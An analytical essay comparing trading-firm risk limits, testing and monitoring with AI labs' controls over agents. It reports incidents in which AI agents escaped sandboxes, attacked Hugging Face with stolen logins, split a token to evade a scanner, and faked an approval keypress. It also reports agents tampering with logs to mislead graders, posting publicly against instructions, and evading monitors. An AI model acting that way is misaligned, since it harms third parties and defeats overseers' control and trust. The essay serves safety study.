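This is good evidence that the model can recognise a dangerous action when it is shown one, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would have done as well during the attack. First, the agents in those runs had no reviewer to deceive, but some tampered with their message logs or printed text to mislead the software that scored their work, and they might have tried to deceive a reviewer too. Second, auto-review "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary", according to OpenAI's documentation. The agents were allowed to use the package store, so a malicious request to it may not have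 been reviewed.

Measuring the models' full abilities is a good reason to let an agent attack the test program freely, but it doesn't explain why attempts to leave the test went unreviewed. Reviewing only those attempts would have interfered with the measurement much less than reviewing everything the agent did.

OpenAI also gave the agents the written instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents get. In early experiments, this reduced their tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99 percent. Trading firms can't use written instructions to make their routers safer.

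### The redesigned network

Before the incident, OpenAI relied heavily on blocking direct connections between the sandboxes and the internet. But the sandboxes could still reach the package store, and some could reach a web cache, a service that fetched web pages for them. Both were connected to the internet. The agents sent requests to the package store that made it contact addresses of their choosing. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough if an agent could reach and exploit a shared service with its own internet access.

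On July 20, OpenAI cut off all outgoing network access for the research sandboxes, and it later removed the package store from them. The new design assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service. High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. Two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the wider group of machines, allow connections only to approved destinations. High-risk runs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content for certain kinds of work. Other research can use the service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case.

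Further controls are meant to stop agents, or a service they have taken over, from changing their own network limits. This part of the design comes closest to "direct and exclusive control". The agents that controlled the package store in early July were like a trading customer running its broker's risk checks.

The web service is probably the weakest part of the new design. On May 26, agents in a research run used the old web cache to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site and sent a Google search through the relay. A service that only returns stored pages couldn't have carried that traffic, but one that fetches live pages might, depending on how much of an agent's request it passes on.

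### Too many ways out

A trading firm's orders take effect only at trading venues, and the firm knows which venues it uses, even if there are many. If it runs separate checks, SEC staff require it to coordinate them so that together they enforce the overall limit. But the capital limit in the American rule need only count orders for securities sent to exchanges and similar venues, so a firm could stay within it while building up a dangerous position in futures. The staff do, however, expect firms to consider their other trading when they choose the limit.

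An agent can use almost any service it can reach as a way out. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July, it restricted the kinds of requests agents could make, but the agents started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Outside OpenAI, some used a public website that takes screenshots of web pages. An agent put a small program into a very long web address and asked the site for a screenshot of the page. The site's browser ran the program, which requested data from other services and displayed the replies on the page. The agent then read the data from the screenshot. In one case, the screenshot contained working credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage.

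An agent's actions outside the lab may also be impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method, and six later record-setting entries credited it. Closing the submission came too late to undo its effects, which is also why the SEC staff won't accept cancelling orders after the event.

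### Harmless steps, harmful result

Better control of the exits would not fix the weakness of judging each action separately. In another case from the same OpenAI post, a model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to get these private solutions from the evaluation's servers, but a scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves, and had its program rejoin them while running, so the scanner never had a complete token to detect. The model openly told the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

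Traders can similarly split a large order into smaller ones, and ESMA warns that this must not get them past a hard limit, which blocks an order outright. Firms can prevent this by adding up the pieces. Twenty orders for 300 shares each total 6,000 shares, which exceeds the 5,000-share limit in the example above. But an agent's actions have no common unit in which to add them up. If an agent reads a file, disguises half a token and starts a program, no total will show that it is stealing someone's work. A person or another model has to work out what the steps are for, and OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reads whole sessions.

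Auto-review can also consider earlier steps, since it gets a record of the session. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work among many sessions. On July 11, one of them read four files in a public dataset. Other agents had taken the data in those files from Hugging Face's internal servers and uploaded it. The agent that read the files never touched those servers, and a reviewer that saw only its session might have found nothing wrong.

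Some of what agents do can be counted, such as the connections they make, the amount of data they send and the files they leave in a shared store. Limits on these would work much as they do in trading. OpenAI's new design includes alarms for unusual volumes of traffic. A cap on what agents could write to the package store would probably have stopped the message board long before it reached 70,000 messages and files, but it might well have let through the single post with 14 Hugging Face logins.

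## Setting limits and deciding who may override them

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, automatically checked the size and value of its orders, and its own reviews found that the checks were working. Yet its mistaken orders disrupted the US stock market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The checks let these orders through because Merrill had set the limits "at levels so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

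### Comparing a limit with normal activity

A simple way to judge a limit is to divide it by normal activity. The SEC gave the figures for one stock, in which the whole market traded around 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order:

5,000,000 ÷ 79,000 ≈ 63

A mistaken order could therefore be as large as 63 days of total trading in that stock and still pass. Some of Merrill's other strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. The firm cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating, so it evidently hadn't needed such high limits.

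The ratio depends on what counts as normal. On May 17, 2013, with less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko, an oil company, for the firm's own account. According to Intercontinental Exchange's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), that was about 12 percent of an average day's volume, which would take about 47 minutes to trade if volume were spread evenly through the day. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck, sent another for 150,000 shares, and told the software to sell aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56. A limit based on daily volume would probably not have caught the order. A better limit would compare the order with what the market can absorb in the time available.

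Senior managers of Merrill's trading businesses chose many of the limits, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the case on the legal blog SEC Actions. These managers would have heard complaints whenever a limit blocked a genuine order. The firm's periodic reviews confirmed that the limits existed and worked, but did not check whether they were set at sensible levels. Merrill had evidence that they weren't, because it asked exchanges to cancel trades as clearly erroneous more than 200 times in a little over three years.

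### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Merrill's limits were all hard, whereas a soft limit only shows a warning that the trader can override. Citigroup's London trading firm had both kinds in place on May 2, 2022, when a trader tried to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. Two British regulators reconstructed the incident in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

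The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the basket's value. The data feed behind it was down, so the system multiplied the number of units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares.

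The order then met these limits:

| What the limit covered | Level | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each stock order | $2 billion | Hard | Blocked some orders |
| Number of shares in each stock order | 200 million | Hard | Blocked some orders |
| Value of each stock order | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| Each stock order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode it |
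| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | Trader overrode it |

The two hard limits stopped 58 of the 349 orders. Those 58 were worth $248 billion. All the warnings, hard and soft, appeared in one pop-up box with 711 lines, and the trader could see only 18 of them without scrolling. The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom. It should have given the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the list. A second box then correctly showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". A clearer list of warnings might therefore not have helped.

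The order went to an algorithm meant to spread the sales over the day. Other controls suspended many of the orders as they ran, but the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. A major index of European shares fell just over four percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

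The trader made the error, but the limits left a great deal to that one person's judgment. An order for a single stock triggered a warning at $50 million and a block only at $2 billion, 40 times higher. Between those amounts, the firm depended on a person reading the pop-up. Citigroup later cut the blocking limit to $250 million, five times the warning limit.

### Limits on the total

Citigroup's London desk also had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. With a limit of $2 billion on each stock, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached nearly $698 billion without any order exceeding its limit. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one there, also at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident.

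That is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. But the client's order behind the trade was worth roughly a billion dollars, and the limit has to allow genuine orders of that size.

A limit on the total also works only if the firm keeps the total up to date. When the SEC (2015) fined Goldman Sachs $7 million over a different trading error, it found that the bank calculated its capital in use only every 30 minutes. The invented firm with the faulty router reached its $2 million limit in under six seconds. For several months, Goldman also left some business units out of the calculation, and it had no automatic way to stop orders once they exceeded the limit. Knight had likewise not linked its capital threshold to anything that could stop its router.

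### Who may lift a limit

The error happened on August 20, 2013. Goldman's options business kept a list of trades it was willing to make, which were supposed to stay inside the bank until a customer's order matched one of them. A configuration error sent about 16,000 of these to the options exchanges as live orders, all priced at $1, in less than an hour. The price checks should have stopped many of them, but Goldman used much looser ones before the market opened than during the day.

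Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when the rate got too high, and these did react. But an employee lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The employee worked in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. Goldman had not properly communicated its rules on lifting the breakers to the people who operated them. The bank faced a potential loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

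The circuit breakers blocked the software, but an employee could override them. Most hard limits work this way. The FCA defines a hard block as one that individual traders can't override, which leaves open whether someone else can. Firms need some way to send genuine orders that are unusually large. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Goldman's employee instead lifted the block for every order that followed.

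Raising a limit can have the same effect as overriding it, and is easier to overlook. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the trigger from 5 percent to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed the new trigger for more than two years. On the day of the mistaken basket, the control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at the old setting.

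The PRA also found that traders in another part of Citigroup had changed a limit on the size of their price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. The number is less alarming because only 31 of the changes were increases, but the traders still controlled their own limit. In early 2021, another team asked to remove some checks that a different system already carried out. A software bug also switched off several others, including the one for duplicate orders. That May, the system generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second.

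### The cost of a low limit

A limit can also cause a loss by working properly, so lowering every limit would not solve the problem. In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed only that the purchase had failed, so they split it into smaller orders and bought 2 million shares just in time. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

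An agent could do similar damage if a limit stopped it halfway through a job, for example after it deleted the old copy of a file but before it wrote the new one. A lab therefore needs to know which actions must be completed together before it decides where a limit can stop the agent.

Soft limits fail in a different way, when people get used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020, a faulty software update wrongly applied price limits to an order at Citigroup, and a trader closed the pop-up and sent the order. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. When most warnings are false, it's reasonable for a busy person to click through them. OpenAI's users did much the same when they allowed every command starting with "python".

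### What an AI lab could count

A lab could set its own hard limits, such as a cap on the number of agents running together. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a limit of 50 would have made it slower and easier to contain. But such a cap does little to limit the harm any one agent can do. In that attack, one agent found the 14 working logins and gave them to the rest.

A limit on hours without human direction might be more useful. The agents needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a rule requiring someone to check the work every eight hours could have interrupted them. But OpenAI's agents also left notes for later agents, so a clock that restarts with each new agent would not measure how long the whole effort had lasted.

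Computing budgets are the easiest limits to enforce, since labs already measure and pay for computing. But the amount of computing an agent uses is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because stealing a password takes very little and a harmless search for a mathematical proof can take a lot.

Writes to outside systems, such as posts, uploads and changes to files, are the closest equivalent to a trading firm's orders. A limit on the number of writes would catch an agent that floods a website, but it wouldn't have caught the model that posted its contest results to GitHub, because that took a single submission.

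The scope of an agent's credentials is probably the best of these measures, because it limits what the agent can reach. An agent that can open only one folder should be able to damage only that folder. But the lab can count only the credentials it has issued, and OpenAI's agents obtained others. They found other people's logins on the web and tricked the package store into giving them administrator credentials.

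### Why none of these works like capital

A trading firm can add up its positions in dollars, whichever stocks they are in, and the total gives a fair idea of the possible loss. A firm that owns $2 million of shares can't lose more than $2 million on them, and over a few minutes it will usually lose only a small part of that. Citigroup lost about 3.4 percent of the value of the shares it mistakenly sold. A firm that has sold shares it doesn't own can lose more than their value, because there is no ceiling on the price. The firm also knows how much capital it has, so it can set its limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

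A lab can't add up the things it counts in this way, because nobody knows how many hours of unsupervised work are as risky as one administrator's password. It could score each kind of action for the harm it might do and limit the total, but the scores would be guesses, whereas a trading firm gets new prices from the market all day.

Even if a lab could estimate its own losses well, limits based only on those losses would be too high because they would ignore harm to others. Trading firms bear much of the loss from their own mistakes, so their capital is a sensible basis for a limit, although the Citigroup and Merrill cases show that other traders can suffer too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's limits.

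The ratio of a limit to normal activity doesn't need a common unit. If the agents in a training run usually leave 50 files in a shared store, a limit of 100 would give a ratio of two, and agents using the store as a message board would soon exceed it. But normal activity changes with every new model. A fixed limit will start to block useful work, and staff will be tempted to raise it and forget about it, as happened at Citigroup in 2020. A limit that automatically follows recent activity would be worse, because in the OpenAI training run where agents' probing steadily increased, it would have risen along with the misbehaviour.

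### Capability thresholds

Labs already have thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what precautions they will take as models become more dangerous. These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. A typical one is the ability to give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has this ability, the lab is supposed to add safeguards before going further.

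A limit on exposure caps how much the lab is risking at a given moment. A model has the same capabilities whether the lab runs ten copies or 10,000, but running 10,000 with administrator passwords is much riskier. A capability threshold doesn't reflect that difference. It also doesn't account for agents gaining access to more machines during the day, whereas a trading firm's capital check accounts for each new order.

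Trading firms often set lower position limits for volatile stocks, because each dollar invested in them is more likely to produce a large loss. A lab could similarly use capability test results to decide how many agents may run and what they may access, with tighter limits for models that are better at breaking into computers. The tests would then affect the model's daily use as well as the decision to start using it.

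### Controls based on outputs

*AI in Trading* (2026) is a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, based on discussions with its members. It argues that risk comes more from the scope and complexity of an AI system's task than from the technique behind it. The FMSB expects practical limits on how far the inner workings of complex models can be explained, so it says firms should focus on monitoring the models' outputs and set stricter controls where those outputs carry more risk.

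If a model recommends buying 10 million shares for reasons nobody can follow, an ordinary limit of 5,000 shares still blocks the order, because the limit depends only on the order's size. FMSB stresses that such limits should be independent and sit outside the AI system. It warns that the situation would change if firms put AI into the control layer. OpenAI has done this with auto-review, which is a reason to put fixed limits around the AI reviewer as well as the agent.

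FMSB's reasoning implies that a lab should put stricter limits on a weaker model that can change training code than on its best model when that model is editing slides. This is a sensible starting point, and it would stop labs from treating every internal use alike. But FMSB's members have an interest in finding that their existing controls are mostly adequate, and the systems they describe have little freedom. Most of their AI models supply a forecast or choose a venue inside a larger program, under human supervision. FMSB found no generative AI, the kind that frontier labs build, trading directly.

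FMSB is more cautious about hypothetical trading agents that learn from their own results. Such an agent might learn to get better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, a form of market manipulation that nobody designed it to use. Each order could still be within the size limit. FMSB concludes that these agents would need independent controls that can detect forbidden patterns of behaviour, and that regulators' current approach to testing would be harder to apply.

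A lab's agent may also go outside its task. The first of OpenAI's agents to leave a file in the package store had been assigned work on a spreadsheet, and a lab that set its limits by task would have rated that work as low risk.

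## Testing a system before staff may use it

A trading firm's limits should be tightest when a program is new. Under RTS 6, before an algorithm first trades, the firm must limit the number of different securities, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm may build up and the number of venues it may use. The introduction to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the adopted text of RTS 6, calls for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring than usual, even if the algorithm has already run well on another venue. By that stage, the firm should have tested the algorithm somewhere it can't trade.

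### How a trading firm installs new software

Suppose the invented firm with the faulty router rewrites the code that counts its purchases. The European Commission requires the firm to test the new version in an environment separate from its live order routing, market data and risk controls. The tests should show that the software does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account. Some replayed data from turbulent days and quickly added data from new ones, but others seemed to simulate only a narrow range of conditions.

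The firm also runs a conformance test, which checks that its software works with the venue's. For example, the router must correctly read the venue's reports of completed purchases. The firm must repeat the test whenever the venue makes a material change to its system, even if the firm has changed nothing.

A person chosen by senior management then has to authorise the new version. The firm records what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

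RTS 6 did not exist in 2012, and Knight's new code might well have passed such tests, since the code worked. But Knight had no second person to check the installation. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedures for developing and installing the router's code, although other groups at the firm had them for theirs. Knight also had no written rule about testing old code left on its servers. With such a rule, it could have found Power Peg's broken counter in 2005.

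Knight installed the code gradually, over several days. This probably taught it little, because the exchange's new programme opened only on August 1, and until then the new function had no live orders to handle. The firms in the FCA's review used a better method. They sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied them closely before trading more. One pilot order through each of Knight's eight servers would probably have revealed the server that kept buying.

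A firm also needs a way to return to the previous version of its software. Articles 5 to 8 of RTS 6 require a firm to be able to switch an algorithm off in stressed markets, but they don't require it to rehearse returning to the previous version. When Knight removed its new code, it restored the old software, but the orders still carried the flag. A rehearsal with the same orders in a test environment could have shown what would happen.

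The firm must retest after any "material change", which ESMA defines as a change that may affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples include trading on a new venue, changing the kill switch and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

### When a model counts as deployed

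An AI model often has no single installation date, because a lab saves versions of it, called snapshots, during training. Staff may already be using one snapshot while the lab trains the next. Any rule that requires tests "before deployment", or a legal waiting period, therefore has to specify which event it applies to.

Labs have begun to choose a point at which to check a model before staff may use it. Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, it added a further check before the model could work in agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI assigns close monitoring and alignment tests,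 which look for misaligned behaviour, to the internal deployment stage.

Anthropic's dividing line makes sense because an agent can act on its own suggestions, while a model that only answers questions needs a person to carry them out. But a single check soon goes out of date. In the OpenAI training run where agents probed the surrounding systems increasingly often, a test at the start would have been a poor guide to the model at the end.

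ESMA's idea of a material change suits this problem better than a launch date. A lab could test a model again after substantial further training, and whenever it gives the model new tools or credentials. Deciding what counts as substantial is hard, because training changes a model continually and fully testing every snapshot would be very expensive.

### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic described its new check in Mythos Preview's system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities and test results. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the first deployable version of the model, while alignment and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Security specialists tested whether the model would steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Other staff checked whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous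 abilities. They also replayed a week of employees' real requests to coding agents to see how the new model would handle them.

The model refused to steal the weights or keys, even under pressure, and the staff found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't. Research leaders reviewed the findings and allowed internal use.

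The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with versions before the final one. Its monitoring also found a case in which the model tried to start another agent with the permission checks turned off. When a control blocked this, the model started the agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that simulated the keypress needed to approve the agent's command.

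Anthropic concluded that the check had not put enough pressure on the model in long sessions. Its automated tester found it hard to produce convincing long sessions, and the small test group couldn't give the model as much variety as the whole staff later did. The worst behaviour was also rare. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

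1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. At a rate of 0.01 percent, testers would need to check about 30,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one such attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002 percent of outputs, and at a rate of 0.0002 percent testers would need to check about 1.5 million. A lab can run many short tests in a day, but sessions that last for hours are much more expensive to repeat.

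A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model had considered this possibility without saying so in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The 24-hour check therefore included a version of the model that staff had altered to suppress this awareness. Trading firms do not have this problem, because an ordinary trading algorithm cannot consider whether the prices it receives come from a simulation.

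Anthropic plans to repeat the check with future models. This seems worthwhile, since it delays use by only a day and could catch a model that would readily steal its own weights. But passing is weak evidence of how the model will behave over weeks of real work.

### OpenAI's pause

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported a similar surprise with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, the model did things that earlier tests had not caught, including the unauthorised GitHub submission and the attempt to disguise a login token.

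OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better.

OpenAI's new monitor, which reads whole sessions, can pause the model and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

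OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or the share of actions that the safeguards caught. It also acknowledged that the model might not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original conditions exactly. If the model doesn't try the forbidden action again, the replay can't show whether the monitor would have caught it. A trading firm can test a repaired check by resending the same faulty orders,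 but a lab would need to run each case many times and count how often the model tried the forbidden action and how often the monitor caught it.

The replay also used only failures that OpenAI already knew about. A monitor could recognise all of them and still miss a new kind of misbehaviour. The weeks of renewed use are a better test of whether it catches new kinds, although they can reveal only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

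OpenAI's severity ratings are open to question too. It gave three examples of the misses:

- The model started a second coding session with a setting called "yolo", which turns off the usual protections and which it didn't need for the task.
- When something it had been using disappeared, the model logged in to other machines in its user's part of the system. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to get into machines belonging to other employees.
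- When some of its processes got stuck, the model issued a command to kill every process that it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The first may well have been minor. Only the timeout kept the third from doing damage, and the same command could have destroyed hours of someone's work. A trading firm would consider a $444 billion order serious even if its connection to the venue failed.

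On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objected that OpenAI had mostly become better at catching the model's attempts. The model still tended to make them, and more capable models will probably find ways past the monitor. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that a lab should treat a training run that produces such a model as a failure and start again, but admitted that this is an extremely high bar.

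OpenAI tried to change the model as well as the monitoring, and it reported that better scores on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But the replay results don't show how much less often the model attempted something forbidden, so they can't settle the objection. Knight could have repaired or deleted Power Peg, but nobody can yet find and remove a model's tendency to get round obstacles as they could a piece of code. For now, a lab that uses such a model has to rely partly on catching its attempts.

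### Harm before approval

OpenAI published this account on the same day its responders found the Hugging Face credentials. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check before wider staff use would have come too late.

RTS 6 treats the test environment as safe, which is reasonable for a trading program that can act only through the connections its firm provides. AI agents sometimes find other connections. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and found attempts to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01 percent, or about 100 per million. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used the internet only to complete its task, often by downloading data that gave it a shortcut.

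A model in training may also be less safe than the version staff or customers eventually use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

OpenAI's written policies only partly provided for this. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for models that reached its "Critical" capability level, and before deployment for models at the lower "High" level. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that risk assessment "may" take place during development but does not require it.

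After the attack, OpenAI moved its checks earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, these would form a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

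Anthropic also changed its assessment after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

OpenAI now tests its sandboxes as well as the models inside them. It had its strongest models look for ways to escape from virtual machines in its new offline training environment, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This is a useful addition to the trading firms' practice of keeping test and live systems apart. Its weakness is that OpenAI tests the sandbox with models it already has, but the sandbox must hold the next, more capable one.

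Stricter isolation also makes a test less like real work. An agent that can't reach the internet or a colleague's files can't misuse them, so some bad behaviour will show up only when staff start using the model. Limited internal use is then like a pilot trade, but the lab must limit what the model can reach as well as who can use it. OpenAI restricted the use of its long-running model, and the model still found a way to post on GitHub.

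## Watching the system while it runs

Tests and pilot trades miss some faults, so a trading firm also has to watch its algorithms for as long as they are sending orders. Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading, such as a sudden flood of orders. A firm that trades in several markets has to monitor them together, because a fault in one can show up as an odd position in another.

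### Who watches a trading algorithm

The trader in charge of an algorithm knows what it is supposed to do and will often be the first to notice when it does something else. But the trader also wants it to keep making money and may wait too long to stop it. Someone from risk management or a separate risk control team therefore has to watch it too. That person must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. A firm may hire another company to do this second round of monitoring.

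Regulators and venues must be able to reach the people on watch at any time. Firms must also test their contact procedures for nights and weekends, so that staff with enough authority can find each other in an emergency. Labs need such procedures too. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, 2026, all weekend dates.

A trading venue may notice a problem before the firm does, and it knows whom to call because every order carries a firm's trading code. When Hugging Face found intruders in its servers, it didn't know whom to call, because the intruders were OpenAI's agents using other people's logins. Its investigation did, however, turn up the name of OpenAI's package-store server.

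### Five seconds

A trading firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it, and the firm must have a process for acting on the alert as soon as possible. In five seconds, the invented firm's faulty router could buy 90,000 shares for $1.8 million. The capital limit stopped the router less than a second after that, before anyone could have done much about an alert.

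Live alerts are more useful for catching problems that the limits don't block. A strategy may lose money steadily through orders of normal size. Its orders may also trigger a venue's circuit breaker, which pauses trading when a price moves too far. RTS 6 specifically requires an alert when that happens.

Knight had no automatic alerts about its financial exposure and relied on people to watch it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. By that rough measure, an alert after five seconds would have come before Knight had lost $1 million. If someone had then taken two minutes to disconnect the router, the loss would have been about $21 million.

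An alert should also go to someone who is required to act on it. The SEC noted that Knight's unread emails had given the firm a chance to fix the fault before the market opened.

Trading firms also monitor for market manipulation, which is slower work. Their software must be able to replay orders and trades, and must usually produce any alerts by the start of the next trading day. A program can detect an oversized position at once, but manipulation is a pattern of orders whose purpose a person often has to judge. At least once a year, firms must review whether the software raises too many false alarms or misses too much. Reading through an AI agent's session is more like looking for manipulation than checking the size of a position.

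### The venue's copy

Monitoring depends on accurate figures, so a firm must check its records against those of its trading venues, brokers and the companies that settle its trades. If they send information in real time, the firm must check it in real time. It must also be able to calculate its total exposure at any moment, which Goldman couldn't do in 2013 with its half-hourly updates.

Many venues offer a feed for this purpose, called a drop copy. When the venue matches an order, it reports the trade to the system that sent the order and sends a duplicate over a separate connection to another of the firm's systems, often one that the risk staff control. The duplicate doesn't pass through the trading software, so a fault in that software can't change it.

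In the example, the faulty router keeps recording that it has bought nothing. The drop copy shows total purchases of 300 shares, then 600, then 900, so the two records disagree from the first trade. The firm can't sound an alarm at every disagreement, because messages take time to arrive and a busy firm's records often disagree briefly. But even if it allowed half a second for the records to match, the router could send only 30 orders in that time. The firm would own at most 9,000 unwanted shares, worth about $180,000, less than a tenth of what it bought before the capital limit stopped it.

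The comparison works because the venue is unlikely to make the same mistake as the firm. The venue runs different software and needs accurate records to settle the trade.

### Reading agents' sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring the coding agents that its own staff use. After a session, an AI model reads everything the agent saw and did, including the reasoning it wrote out as it worked (its chain of thought). The model looks for misaligned behaviour and passes suspect cases to people, with a target of 30 minutes for the more serious ones. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local setups.

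The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past controls, using other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It hadn't found any deliberate sabotage. Some cases were hard to interpret. An automatic process asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to answer with instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, but others read it as an attempt to make the questions stop. A trading firm, by contrast, can see that a position is too large without working out why the algorithm took it.

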